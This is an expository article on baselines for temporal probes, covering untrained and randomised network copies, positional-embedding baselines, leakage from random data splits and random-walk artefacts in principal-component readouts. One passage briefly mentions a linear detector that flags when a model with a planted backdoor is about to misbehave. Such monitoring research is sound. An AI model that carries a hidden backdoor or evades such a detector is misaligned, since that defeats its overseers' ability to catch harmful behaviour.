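# Untrained-network and shuffled-sequence baselines for decoding elapsed time from hidden states

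## What a temporal probe measures and why it needs a baseline

A temporal probe is a small model that predicts how far a neural network has got through a sequence, using only the network's internal activity at one moment. It may predict position, the index of a step or word counted from the start, or elapsed time, the number of steps or seconds since a specified event such as the onset of a tone. Machine-learning researchers fit temporal probes to language models and other networks to test whether the networks keep track of time. Neuroscientists fit similar models to neural recordings from animals and usually call them decoders.

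Temporal probes often succeed, even on untrained networks, so a good score on a trained network may not be evidence of anything it learned. To judge the score, one needs to know what it would have been without training.

### Hidden states

A hidden state is the vector of activations that a network holds at one step, at one layer. A recurrent network updates its hidden state step by step. For a simple recurrent network of the Elman type, *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) gives an update of this form:

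h(t+1) = tanh(W·h(t) + U·u(t) + b)

Here h(t) is the hidden state at step t, u(t) is the input, W and U are weight matrices, b is a constant offset, and the tanh function maps every entry to a value between −1 and 1. The network applies the same rule with the same weights at every step, so anything it retains of the past must be stored in h. In an untrained network the weights are random, but the state after fifty steps is still the result of applying the rule fifty times.

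A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, works differently. It takes a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token up through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe this running vector as a residual stream, to which each layer adds its output:

stream after layer ℓ = stream before layer ℓ + attention output + MLP output

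The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token separately. Only attention moves information between tokens. A token's hidden state at a layer is the value of its residual stream there. Because layers add to the stream, a signal present at the input can persist to the last layer. In many transformers, one such signal is the positional embedding, a vector that depends only on a token's position and is added to the token's own vector at the input.

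Attention computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares each query with the keys, turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. Language models that produce text from left to right also apply a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) defines the score between token m and token n as the dot product qₘ·kₙ when m ≥ n and minus infinity otherwise, which gives later tokens a weight of zero. The first token therefore averages over one value and the five-hundredth over five hundred, both before and after training.

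### Kinds of probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines a probe as a function that maps a model's representation of an input at some layer to a property of interest. The researcher fits this function on labelled examples without changing the model's weights. Belinkov stresses that the resulting score depends on the choice of probe and the probe's dataset as well as on the model.

The usual probe is linear. It predicts time as a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries plus a constant, so it succeeds only if the states advance with time along some straight direction. A small neural probe can also follow curves. Chi and colleagues used a two-layer probe with a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, between the layers.

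In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) instead used a principal-component readout. They took vectors for successive segments of a long text, found the single direction along which those vectors vary most, and checked whether the segments fall along it in their true order. They used the time labels only to decide which end of that direction counts as early. This readout has almost no freedom to fit the labels, so if it works, time must be a dominant source of variation in the vectors. It will miss a temporal signal that is readable but small compared with the other variation.

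How powerful should a probe be? *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that a high-capacity probe may learn the probing task itself, in which case the score reflects the probe more than the network. Belinkov reports the opposite argument from Pimentel and colleagues, who hold that the best estimate of how much information a representation contains comes from the most complex probe. The disagreement is partly about the question. Someone who asks whether time is there at all should allow curves; someone who asks whether a simple readout could get at it should not. Either way, the same probe has to go on the trained network and on the baseline, or the comparison will mix up the networks with the probes. (Control tasks, which test how much a probe can memorise from arbitrary labels, come at the problem from another side.)

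### Scores and the guessing floor

R², the coefficient of determination, compares the probe's squared errors with the spread of the true times:

R² = 1 − Σ(t − t̂)² / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is the true time, t̂ the predicted time and t̄ the mean of the true times. A perfect probe scores 1 and a probe that always answers the mean scores 0. On data that the probe did not see in fitting, R² can fall below 0, which means that the probe did worse than the mean would have done. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted and the true time, in steps or seconds. Rank correlation ignores distances and looks only at order. In the version that Pink and colleagues used, Kendall's τ, one takes every pair of moments, counts the pairs that come out in the right order, subtracts those in the wrong order and divides by the total number of pairs. The result runs from −1 for a full reversal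 to 1 for perfect order.

These scores can disagree badly. Suppose an untrained unit's activity starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth at every step. A linear probe fitted to it over 100 steps puts them all in the right order, so τ is 1. Its R² is only 0.46, because the activity drops steeply at first and then barely changes, which a straight line fits poorly. A small neural probe could learn the curve and, without noise, recover the step almost exactly.

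Every score also has a floor, the value that guessing achieves. Suppose the true times are uniform between 0 and T and the probe has no information about them. It then minimizes mean absolute error by always answering the midpoint, T/2. The error is uniform between 0 and T/2, so it averages T/4. For 512 positions this gives 128, the figure that Chi and colleagues state for their experiment. The mean does not show that the midpoint guess is nearly right in the middle of the sequence and about 256 positions wrong at either end, so it is worth plotting error against position as well.

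The same arithmetic applies to brain recordings. *Neural population dynamics and temporal context cells in macaque medial parietal cortex* describes a decoder that sorts moments of an eight-second video into 32 bins of 250 milliseconds. Always guessing the midpoint of that video gives an average error of about two seconds. When a decoder only has to tell two moments apart, guessing is right half the time.

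### Present, learned and used

A probe that predicts elapsed time better than guessing shows that the hidden states contain information about time. It doesn't show that training put the information there or that the network uses it for its task, though researchers usually want to conclude one or the other.

A probe can decode information that a network did not learn in training, as a case from chemistry shows. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) uses linear probes to read chemical properties from the internal activity of a network that builds candidate drug molecules. The same probes, fitted to an identical network with random weights on the same 32,054 molecules, scored within 0.036 of the trained network on every property. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.586 with training and 0.581 without, and the untrained network did slightly better on molecular size and weight. Only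 the trained network produces high-reward molecules that chemists could make, but the probes did not detect this difference. Similar results exist for language, and *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020) notes them for untrained recurrent networks.

Arithmetic offers an unusually clean test of whether a network uses the information present in its hidden states. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to report one digit of a number N written in base B, where a third input, D, picks out the digit. The textbook method divides N by B to the power D, rounds down, and takes the remainder after division by B. The networks got 99.83% of unseen number-and-base combinations right, and linear probes recovered the quotient from the hidden states of the token that holds D, with an R² of 0.96. These results alone do not show that the network works out the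 quotient there and passes it on to the output.

Darade and Thorat tested this by replacing what the output positions read from that token with what those positions would have read in a different problem. If the other problem differed only in N, or only in B, the answer never changed. If it differed only in D, the answer switched to that of the other problem 99.84% of the time. A quotient depends on all three inputs, so the output positions cannot have been relying on a quotient from that token. The quotient was also substantially decodable before training. The experiment covers only one task and one small architecture, but a single counterexample is enough to show that a network need not use what a probe can decode. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties from the representations of the language model BERT and measured the effect on its predictions.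 They similarly found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task.

Sometimes it is enough to show that a signal is present in the hidden states. Barez and colleagues discuss a linear detector that flags when a model with a planted backdoor is about to misbehave. Such a detector works if it flags the misbehavior, whether or not the model relies on the signal. Most claims about internal clocks go beyond the presence of a signal.

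### Why time is an unusual target

This problem affects probes for any property, but it is worse for time because a probe can decode time from so many different cues. A part-of-speech probe has to give different labels to different words, and often to the same word in different sentences. The labels for a position probe follow the same order in every sequence, so the probe can use anything that changes consistently as the sequence goes on, whatever its function.

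Stine and Jazayeri (2025), in *Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing*, give a general condition for decoding time from neural activity. They treat the activity of a population of neurons as a point moving through a space with one axis per neuron. If the point never returns to a position it has already visited, each position on its path corresponds to exactly one moment, and a decoder can in principle read off the time. A steady ramp, a chain of neurons that fire one after another, and irregular fluctuations that never repeat all meet this condition. Stine and Jazayeri add that the same patterns appear in decision-making, motor planning and working memory, so finding one of them is poor evidence that a circuit exists to keep time.

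Individual neurons need not track time. De Corte, Akdoğan and Balsam (2022), in *Temporal scaling and computing time in neural circuits*, illustrate this with three simulated neurons whose firing rates rise and fall erratically. No single rate corresponds to elapsed time, but if each neuron repeats its pattern on every trial, the three rates together identify each moment. Physical systems in general carry time in their combined features. *Biological and Cognitive Frameworks for a Mental Timeline* uses the seasons as its example. Winter differs from summer in foliage, temperature and rainfall, though nothing in either state determines which comes first. A probe does not have to infer the order, because the researcher supplies it with the labels.

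Recordings from mice show that a timing signal can easily be mistaken for prediction. In *Intrinsic timing, not temporal prediction, underlies ramping dynamics*, Huang, Shamsnia and colleagues (2026) repeatedly presented mice with a brief flash and tone while recording from visual and parietal cortex. The activity of many neurons ramped up or down between stimuli, a pattern that neuroscientists have widely interpreted as a prediction of the next event. But the same ramps appeared in mice new to the stimuli, at random intervals that left little to predict, and the activity looked like a slow return to rest after each stimulus. Elapsed time could be decoded from every group of neurons, which Huang and colleagues say one should expect of any signal that varies over time. It is unknown whether the mice use this information.

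Learning can still add to the time information already present. In *Learning enhances encoding of time and temporal surprise*, decoders recovered time better from the sensory cortex of trained mice than from that of naïve mice or mice that had only been repeatedly exposed to the stimuli. The conclusions of both experiments depend on comparisons with naïve animals, although a naïve mouse is a much weaker control than a network with random weights because it already has a lifetime of sensory experience.

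Information about elapsed time can also leak in from outside the system under study. *Eye movement kinematics reveal novel circadian organization of sleep substates* reports that a linear decoder recovered progress through a waking period from zebrafish neural activity with an R² of 0.60. Decoding from the fish's behaviour alone gave an R² of 0.12 and beat chance in some of the animals.

Artificial networks have three standard baselines. Probing an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights measures how much of the score comes from the architecture and inputs rather than from learning. Probing the positional embeddings alone measures how much of the answer was already in the network's input. Probing hidden states from shuffled sequences tests whether the score depends on the order of the content or whether the step count alone is enough to produce it.

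Such comparisons can considerably change how a result looks. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether one action of an AI agent depends on an earlier one. Its score is the probability that it ranks a true dependency above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 0.869 on the trained model's hidden states and 0.755 on those of an untrained copy. Five numbers describing where the two actions fell in the run gave 0.792 without using a model, because the agent's customer-service tasks nearly always follow the same sequence: find the user, fetch the order, then change or cancel it.

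## Setting up the test: the time label, the held-out data and the randomised copy

Before fitting a temporal probe, researchers have to decide what number it should predict, which data to hold out for the test, and how to randomise the network that serves as the baseline. The choice of test data alone has reversed published results.

### The time label

The simplest time labels are position in the sequence and time elapsed since an event, such as a tone. If the tone always comes at step 20, elapsed time is just position minus 20 and no probe can distinguish the two, so the experimenter has to vary the onset. Even then the labels stay correlated. If onsets vary evenly over a range of 40 steps and each sequence runs for 60 steps after the tone, a probe given only the position can still predict the time since the tone with an R² of about 0.69. A probe of the hidden states has to exceed that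 figure to give evidence that they encode more than position.

Some researchers divide position by sequence length and predict the fraction completed. Under a causal mask, the hidden state at token 100 is the same whether the text stops at token 120 or token 1,000. The fraction can therefore be decoded from a left-to-right model only to the extent that the text so far predicts the total length. If all the sequences have the same length, the fraction is the position divided by a constant.

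Story time is the time that passes in the world a text describes. A novel can cover ten years in a sentence or return to a character's childhood in its ninth chapter, so story time doesn't always track position in the text. In most texts the two mostly advance together, so a probe for story time needs test passages in which events appear out of order.

A process variable measures how far some procedure has got. Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Clocks*, used one to look for a clock in masked diffusion language models, which do not write from left to right. Such a model starts with a response made up entirely of mask tokens, which are blank placeholders, and at each step replaces some of them with words until none remain. The model never receives the step number. Rulli and colleagues asked whether its hidden states nevertheless contain the progress made so far, which they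 define as

τ = 1 − (masked tokens in the response) / (length of the response)

The study used two models, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream, with 300 examples for fitting the probes and 100 for validation. A five-layer neural probe received the hidden state of one token at a time. On LLaDA-1.5, its R² was above 0.5 at every layer for both masked and unmasked tokens, and the results for Dream were similar. Linear probes did well in the early and middle layers but no better than guessing the mean in the last layers.

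The input determines τ exactly. The formula uses only the number of masked tokens and a length, so a short program that counts masks would score an R² of 1 without any network. The model cannot carry a count from one step to the next, because its only input at each step is the current, partly masked text. The probes can show that a property of the whole response reaches the hidden state of a single token.

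An untrained network would probably manage that too. These models have no causal mask, so every token attends to the whole text. With random weights of the usual small size, attention comes close to a plain average of the value vectors, and that average depends on how many of the tokens are masks:

attention output ≈ m · v(mask) + (1 − m) · v(words)

Here m is the share of masks in the whole input, v(mask) is the value vector of the mask token, and v(words) is the average value vector of the words. As m falls, the output moves in a straight line from v(mask) to v(words). This should be clearest at masked tokens, since they all enter the network with the same token vector. The prompt would add a little noise, because its length affects m but not τ.

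Rulli and colleagues found elapsed time slightly easier to decode from masked tokens. However, they report neither an untrained copy nor a mask-count baseline, so it is unknown how much of the R² comes from training. Their baselines were always guessing the mean, linear probes, and a control for a separate experiment on whether the signal affects the output.

In that experiment, they averaged the hidden states of all response tokens at each of 100 levels of progress. They then shifted the states at a late layer by the difference between two of these averages. Shifting LLaDA's states toward a later stage made its predictions more confident, and shifting them toward an earlier stage made its predictions less confident. Random shifts of the same size had no consistent effect. These results are evidence that the model uses the progress information, which a decoding score cannot show.

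But most response tokens are masks early in the process and words later, so the average would move from a typical masked state to a typical word state even if no single token's state held any information about progress. The shift may raise confidence simply because it makes masked positions resemble those the model has already filled. Averaging masked and unmasked tokens separately would help settle this. Rulli and colleagues also conclude that the signal is not purely a progress counter. When they shifted Dream toward the final stage, it ended its answers too early, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 68.8 to 23.1.

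When the label is a process variable, it is worth writing the label as a formula in the input before fitting anything, and reporting how well the formula does alone.

### Test data that does not leak

A fair test requires, at minimum, sequences that were not used to fit the probe. Sequences from the same document share names and a topic, so they should all go on the same side of the split. Words can also indicate position, as when letters open with a greeting, and testing on vocabulary absent from the fitting data removes that cue. Holding out positions instead tests whether the probe can predict time points that were absent from the fitting data. The next section works out how well positional embeddings alone do on this test.

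The mistake to avoid is pooling all the hidden states and assigning them to the training and test sets at random. Suppose a hidden state with many dimensions drifts aimlessly for 1,000 steps, each state being the previous one plus a small random change. Put a random 80% of the steps in the training set. A test step then has at least one immediate neighbour in the training set 96% of the time. A probe that finds the most similar training state and copies its label will be wrong by about one step on average, where guessing would be wrong by 250. Yet there is no clock here. On a second run the state drifts in other directions, and the stored examples are useless. (Its distance from the starting point does tend to grow with time on every run. A nonlinear probe could learn that, but it is a real regularity and would survive a fair test.)

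*Open reviews* (2025) makes the same point about brain scans, natural language and almost any time series. The cause is autocorrelation, a signal's tendency to resemble its recent past.

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the variance in a token's hidden state can be reconstructed from a weighted sum of earlier states. In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, up to 80% could be reconstructed with 500 tokens of context. Some of that is expected by chance, since 500 random directions would capture about 22% of the variance in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions and 12% in Llama's 4,096. The rest is still large, so the state of a randomly chosen test token usually overlaps with states the probe was trained on.

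The harm from random splits is best documented in research on brain scores, which measure how well a regression can predict a person's brain activity from a language model's hidden states for the same text. Temporal probes predict time instead of brain activity, but random splits leak training information into the held-out data in the same way.

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) re-examined three datasets used in an influential earlier study, which had found that the language model GPT2-XL accounted for all the explainable (non-noise) variance in one of them. That dataset came from two experiments in which volunteers read short passages in a scanner, one sentence at a time. One experiment had 96 passages with 384 sentences, and the other had 72 passages with 243. Earlier studies had split the sentences into training and test sets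 at random, so a test sentence often had neighbours from its own passage in the training set.

Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that contained no linguistic information. They gave every sentence its own axis and then blurred the values between neighbouring sentences of the same passage. The resulting vectors record only which sentences were close together in time. With random splits, this predictor beat GPT2-XL in both experiments. It also accounted for 81.5% of the brain variance that GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 62.7% in the second.

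GPT2-XL's early and late layers predicted brain activity best with random splits, but its middle layers did best when whole passages were held out. Across layers, the two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.93 in the first experiment and −0.76 in the second, so a researcher who used random splits to choose a layer would have chosen one that predicted poorly on held-out passages.

The study also offers an explanation for why GPT2-XL with random weights predicts brain activity surprisingly well, which some researchers had taken as a sign that the transformer architecture is inherently brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues tested ten random copies with whole passages held out. Sentence length and position in the passage accounted for 98.4% of what the copies explained in one experiment and 100% in the other.

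A network doesn't have to be trained for its hidden states to reflect a sentence's position and length. Random positional embeddings still give sentences at the same place in a passage similar vectors. Length affects the hidden states through the first layer's activation function, which turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average. Feghhi and colleagues summed the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence, so this positive part grew with every extra word. Summing hidden states over segments before fitting a temporal probe will introduce the same signal, but taking the mean over tokens avoids the build-up.

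*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 45 models on the same three datasets. With random splits, GPT2-XL never did significantly better than the blurred predictor. With whole passages, sentences or stories held out, the blurred predictor's score necessarily fell to zero, because a new passage shares no axis with the old ones. GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed significantly above the blurred predictor's, so the language model did contain real predictive information. For the untrained version, position and word rate (the number of words per brain sample) accounted for more than 98% of the explained variance in every dataset.

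With random splits, the results often seemed to support the well-known conclusion that models better at predicting the next word are also better at predicting brain activity. With contiguous splits, Hadidi and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two among models that take context into account. They limit this finding to the three datasets and note that studies with longer and more natural stories often do find the correlation. They also identified eight studies that used random splits, only one of which clearly reports doing so.

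In two of the datasets, position correlates with the structure of the text, so the brain responses it predicts may partly be responses to language rather than an artefact. One argument for random splits is that they expose the regression to more topics, but Hadidi and colleagues got most of that benefit without them by choosing test passages whose topics also had other passages in the training set.

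For a temporal probe, the natural block to hold out is a whole sequence, because the probe is then tested on new material at familiar time points. This isn't possible with a single long recording, because holding out a stretch also removes its time points from the training set. A low score could then be due to either the new material or the new time points. A gap on each side of the held-out stretch prevents leakage between it and the neighbouring training data.

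### Drift that looks like a clock

A fair split protects a probe that learns from labels. A readout that barely uses labels, such as the principal-component readout of Pink and colleagues, also needs protection, because aimless drift can pass this kind of test perfectly.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out why. They considered a random walk with many more dimensions than steps, in which each point is the last one plus random noise with no preferred direction. Up to a constant factor, the walk's coordinate on the k-th principal component at step t of n is

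cos(πkt / n)

and that component holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. For the first component, the share is 61%, and the cosine falls steadily from 1 at the start to −1 at the end. Every step comes out in the right order, so the rank correlation with time is perfect. A straight line fitted to this one component recovers the step number with an R² of 0.986.

The squared distance between two points of a random walk grows in proportion to the number of steps between them. The two ends are the farthest apart, so the direction of greatest spread, the first principal component, runs from one to the other, and the remaining points fall in between. If we compute this component separately for each text, a correct order is therefore weak evidence of a clock. The evidence is much stronger if the direction found in one set of texts also puts other texts in order, because independent random walks share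 no direction.

If the drift combines noise with a constant push, the first principal component lies along the direction of the push. If it combines noise with a pull toward some centre, the components are still waves, but the variance is spread more evenly among them. When the sequence is long enough and the pull strong enough, the order of the waves can depend on chance, and the first component may no longer follow time.

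The same mathematics produces a parabola when the second component is plotted against the first, because the second completes a full cycle while the first completes half of one, and cos(2x) = 2cos²(x) − 1. Statisticians call such curves horseshoes. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) traces them to data with a hidden order in which only the similarities between near neighbours are informative, and finds one among members of the US House of Representatives mapped by their votes. Rulli and colleagues report a similar parabola, shared across layers, in the average states of diffusion models. Averages that change smoothly with progress should form one anyway, so the shape adds little evidence beyond their order.

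Neuroscientists call the wave-shaped components phantom oscillations because they look like rhythms in data that has none. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's study of misleading patterns, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that the methods that produce such components optimise a particular statistical feature of the data. The result can look simple and intuitive but still be the wrong explanation.

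To test how far real language-model states differ from a smooth signal whose statistics don't depend on position, Lubana and colleagues made two artificial comparisons, which they call surrogates. One shuffles the hidden states within each sequence, which keeps the states but destroys their order. The other takes the table of similarities between positions and replaces each entry with the average for all pairs the same distance apart. This keeps the typical similarity between neighbours but removes any dependence on where they fall in the sequence.

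The real states differed from both surrogates. The number of independent directions in which they vary from text to text rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly flat in the shuffled version. The similarity between a token and those 5 to 20 places before it also changed along the sequence. Such trends are common to many texts, so a probe could use them on new sequences without any leak. However, Lubana and colleagues looked only at trained models, so the trends may not come from training.

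The averaged similarities are more useful to imitate when checking a probe. One can generate random sequences whose neighbouring steps are about as similar, label the steps, and run the sequences through the whole procedure, including the split. These sequences share nothing that marks the time, so a high score on them indicates a leak.

### The randomised copy

The remaining ingredient is a network with random weights. There are several ways to make one, and they do not give the same baseline.

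*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of randomising Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The paper studied sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features, only a few of them active at once. Researchers often score these features automatically by having a language model describe when a feature is active, then measuring how well the description picks out the right words. In the larger models, features from randomised transformers scored about as well as features from trained ones. A control that gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred scored near chance.

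The table lists their variants along with permuted weights, another option that they did not test.

| Copy | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialisation | The architecture and the original scale of the weights | Everything that training did |
| Trained weights, permuted within each matrix | The exact values in each matrix, including extreme ones | Their arrangement |
| Random weights with each trained matrix's mean and variance | The average size of the weights | Their arrangement and any extreme values |
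| The same, with trained embeddings | Also the learned vector for each token | What the layers learned |
| Trained weights, fresh noise for each token | What the layers learned | The identity of the tokens |

Comparing the trained model with a freshly initialised copy shows what training added, which is the most natural question to ask. The Pythia release includes the weights from before the first training step, so the exact starting point is available for those models. For most others, researchers have to build the copy from the model's configuration, and it is worth checking that the software initialises weights as the developers did.

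However, training changes the size of the weights as well as their arrangement. Heap and colleagues found that copies with matched means and variances resembled the trained model more closely than the fresh copy did, and they suspect that weight size is the reason. Weight size is also likely to affect how well elapsed time can be decoded. Larger query and key weights make attention concentrate on fewer tokens, which changes the average that each token receives. In a recurrent network, weight size helps determine how quickly the trace of an early input fades. Running both copies takes little compute. If a trained network beats a fresh copy but not a matched one, the advantage may come from larger weights and not from anything specific that the network learned about time.

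Deciding whether the randomised copy should keep the trained embeddings takes more care with temporal probes than with most others. If the model has learned positional embeddings, keeping them gives the randomised copy a position signal that came from training. The comparison then measures what the layers add to the embeddings, which is useful to know but is not the whole effect of training. Heap and colleagues did not face this problem because Pythia adds no positional vectors at the input. Studies of models that do should decide separately whether to keep the token embeddings and the positional embeddings, and report both choices.

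One random copy is not enough, because results vary between copies. Of the ten that Feghhi and colleagues tested in their first experiment, six predicted brain activity best from the input layer, three from the layer after it, and one from layer 19. If training made no difference to the score, a trained network would beat all ten random copies by luck one time in eleven. With nineteen copies, that chance falls to one in twenty.

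Picking the best layer gives a network an advantage, because the highest of 48 noisy scores tends to be too high. It is cleaner to choose the layer on validation data, separately for each network. Hadidi and colleagues chose it on the test data, to match the study they were checking, but they compensated by also picking the best of 48 blur widths for the blurred predictor, one for each of GPT2-XL's layers. They got nearly identical results when they chose on validation data.

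The probe also needs refitting for every copy, since a direction that encodes time in one network has no such meaning in another. Random networks often have hidden states that are much larger or smaller than those of trained networks. Most linear probes include a penalty on large weights, and the same penalty restricts the probe more when the hidden states are small. Researchers can avoid mistaking this for an effect of training by rescaling every entry of the hidden state to the same variance, using only the training data, and then tuning the penalty separately for each copy.

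## The baseline from positional embeddings alone

When a transformer has positional embeddings, a temporal probe may only be recovering position information supplied in the input. Measuring how much of the probe's score comes from these embeddings takes very little compute, because most of the work doesn't involve attention.

### Running the baseline

The procedure first fits the probe to the table of positional embeddings, which has one row per position. It then takes the texts from the main experiment, adds each token's vector to the vector for its position, and fits the probe to the sums. These sums are the hidden states at layer 0. Some models, including BERT, normalise the sum before passing it on, and for these the probe should use the normalised version. Finally, the procedure fits the same kind of probe at each deeper layer, with the same split of the data.

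If a deeper layer scores no better than layer 0, there is no reason to think the layers track time. A higher score is ambiguous, because the layers may have computed position or may have shrunk the token's contribution to the hidden state, making the same positional signal easier to decode. Probing the positional embedding table alone helps distinguish these cases by showing how well the probe does without interference from token embeddings. A layer that beats the table has either added information about position or rearranged it into a form the probe can decode more easily.

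The positional embedding table has only one row for each position, so the only meaningful way to test a probe on it is to hold out positions. At layer 0 and above, one can also test the probe on new sequences at positions from its training set, and the two tests can give completely different results.

### Sinusoidal embeddings

The original transformer used a fixed formula. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, filled the embedding for position t with pairs of waves:

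entry 2i = sin(t / 10000^(2i/d))

entry 2i + 1 = cos(t / 10000^(2i/d))

Here d is the width of the embedding and i numbers the pairs from 0 to d/2 − 1. The first pair completes a cycle about every six positions, and each later pair is slower. At a width of 512, the slowest sine has a wavelength of about 60,600 positions. The first 1,000 positions cover a sixtieth of its cycle, where a sine is almost a straight line. Multiplying the value of this sine by 9,647 therefore recovers any of those positions with an error of less than two positions.

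A linear probe therefore succeeds here even if the network has learned nothing. Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, confirmed this with a linear regression on 512 sinusoidal embeddings. The regression's mean error on held-out positions was 0.0.

*Position Information in Transformers* (2021), an overview of position encoding schemes, notes that the dot product of two sinusoidal embeddings depends only on the distance between their positions. Moving k positions along rotates each sine-cosine pair by a fixed angle, so one linear map carries every embedding to the one k positions later. *CAPE* (2021) proposes computing the sinusoids for audio from timestamps in seconds, so the input contains elapsed time itself.

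Token vectors can add a lot of noise for the probe. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the token embeddings by √d before adding the sinusoidal positional embeddings. If the token entries start with a variance of 1/d, a common choice, this scaling raises their variance to 1. The slowest sine rises by only 0.10 over 1,000 positions, so on its own it would give an R² below 0.001. But the probe can combine the 115 of 256 sine-cosine pairs that have wavelengths longer than 1,000 positions. The slow trends then add up, while the noise mostly cancels because it differs from entry to entry. For random tokens and plenty of fitting data, the best linear probe should reach an R² of about 0.94 (a calculation, not a published measurement).

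### Learned embeddings before training

Many later models replaced the waves with a table of adjustable numbers:

h(t) = E_token[x(t)] + E_pos[t]

where x(t) is the token at position t and each E is a table with one row per entry. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, follow the recipe of the language model GPT-2 and fill both tables with random numbers of mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. Row 500 is then no more similar to row 501 than to row 3, so the table has no order of any kind. A linear probe can still get a high score from it, as the following calculation shows.

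If the embedding width d is at least the number of positions n, the probe has at least as many adjustable weights as there are positions. It can then fit any set of labels exactly, even scrambled ones in which position 1 is labeled 700 and position 2 is labeled 13.

If n is larger than d, an exact fit is generally impossible, but the expected score is

R² ≈ d / (n − 1)

Once their mean is subtracted, the n labels form a vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The probe can fit only the part of this vector that lies in the span of the table's d columns. For a random table, that span is a random subspace, so on average it captures a share d/(n − 1) of the vector's squared length, whether the labels are in order or scrambled. This share is the probe's R². A random table the size of the smallest GPT-2's, with 1,024 positions and a width of 768, gives an average R² of 0.75.

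Adding token vectors of equal variance brings this down to about 0.31. One might expect equal noise to halve the score, to about 0.38. But a random table varies more in some directions than in others, and a direction with variance λ keeps only λ/(λ + σ²) of its contribution when the noise has variance σ². The weak directions lose more than half and the strong ones don't make up for it. (The calculation assumes plenty of data and tokens that are unrelated to position.)

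The score of 0.31 carries over in full to new sequences, because position 500, for example, has the same vector in every text. It disappears on held-out positions, because their vectors are unrelated to those the probe was fitted on, and the probe can do no better than guess the mean. Without a penalty on large weights, the probe does far worse. If it were fitted to 819 rows of the bare table and tested on the other 205, its R² would be roughly −16.

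A probe can tell positions apart perfectly using a random embedding table, even though the table has no ordered time axis. Testing the probe on new sequences therefore can't show whether such an axis exists. A classifier with a separate output for each position can't show this either, because it never uses the fact that 12 lies between 11 and 13. Testing for an ordered axis requires holding out positions. Leaving out every fifth position tests whether the probe can interpolate between close neighbours, and leaving out whole blocks is a stricter test.

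A network may not need the order. Zhong and Andreas trained only the token embeddings and output layer of two-layer transformers, leaving the positional embeddings and everything in between random. The networks still solved addition with a fixed modulus and the balancing of parentheses with 100% accuracy, and found a marked item in a list 98.5% of the time. On ten-digit addition they managed only 48.5%, while networks whose positional embeddings were trained as well reached 100%. (The causal mask gave all of these networks a second source of position, which the next section takes up.)

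### Learned embeddings after training

Training usually gives the table some order, but the amount varies greatly between models. Wang and Chen ran their regression on the tables of GPT-2, which processes text from left to right, and of two encoders, BERT and its relative RoBERTa, which use the words on both sides of a token. They also trained a classifier to pick the later of two positions.

| Positional embeddings | Mean error on held-out positions | Wrong order for a pair |
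|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal | 0.0 | 5.1% |
| GPT-2 | 1.0 | 1.6% |
| RoBERTa | 6.1 | 7.2% |
| BERT | 34.1 | 19.7% |

Wang and Chen conclude that the encoders' embeddings do not learn absolute position. This seems too strong, since the embeddings do better than guessing, which would give a mean error of 128 and the wrong order half the time. BERT's embedding table is coarsely ordered. The similarity between its embeddings changes abruptly at position 128 because BERT trained first on texts of 128 tokens and only later on texts of 512.

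Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, used a linear probe to identify a token's position. It was almost perfect on the lowest three layers of BERT and RoBERTa, and less accurate on higher layers. This result is compatible with Wang and Chen's, although the two seem opposed. Luo and colleagues used a classifier with 300 outputs and tested it on new sentences, so the embeddings only had to be distinct, whereas Wang and Chen tested a regression on unseen positions, which required the embeddings to be in order.

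Luo and colleagues also found that a few entries of the hidden state have extreme values for nearly every token. In BERT, entry 557 is the smallest in 96.6% of vectors. They traced this outlier to the embedding of the first position, where the same entry is extreme. They also found that the entry contributed far more than average to the position probe. When they trained RoBERTa without positional embeddings, no such outliers appeared.

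Both pieces of evidence have a weakness. The probe had no constant term, and an entry with a large value for every token can serve as one, so such an entry may receive a high contribution even if it varies little with position. The RoBERTa without positional embeddings barely learned its task. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are, was 354, compared with 4.3 for the normal version. That failure could explain its lack of outliers. Regardless, a large weight in a temporal probe is poor evidence that the entry encodes time.

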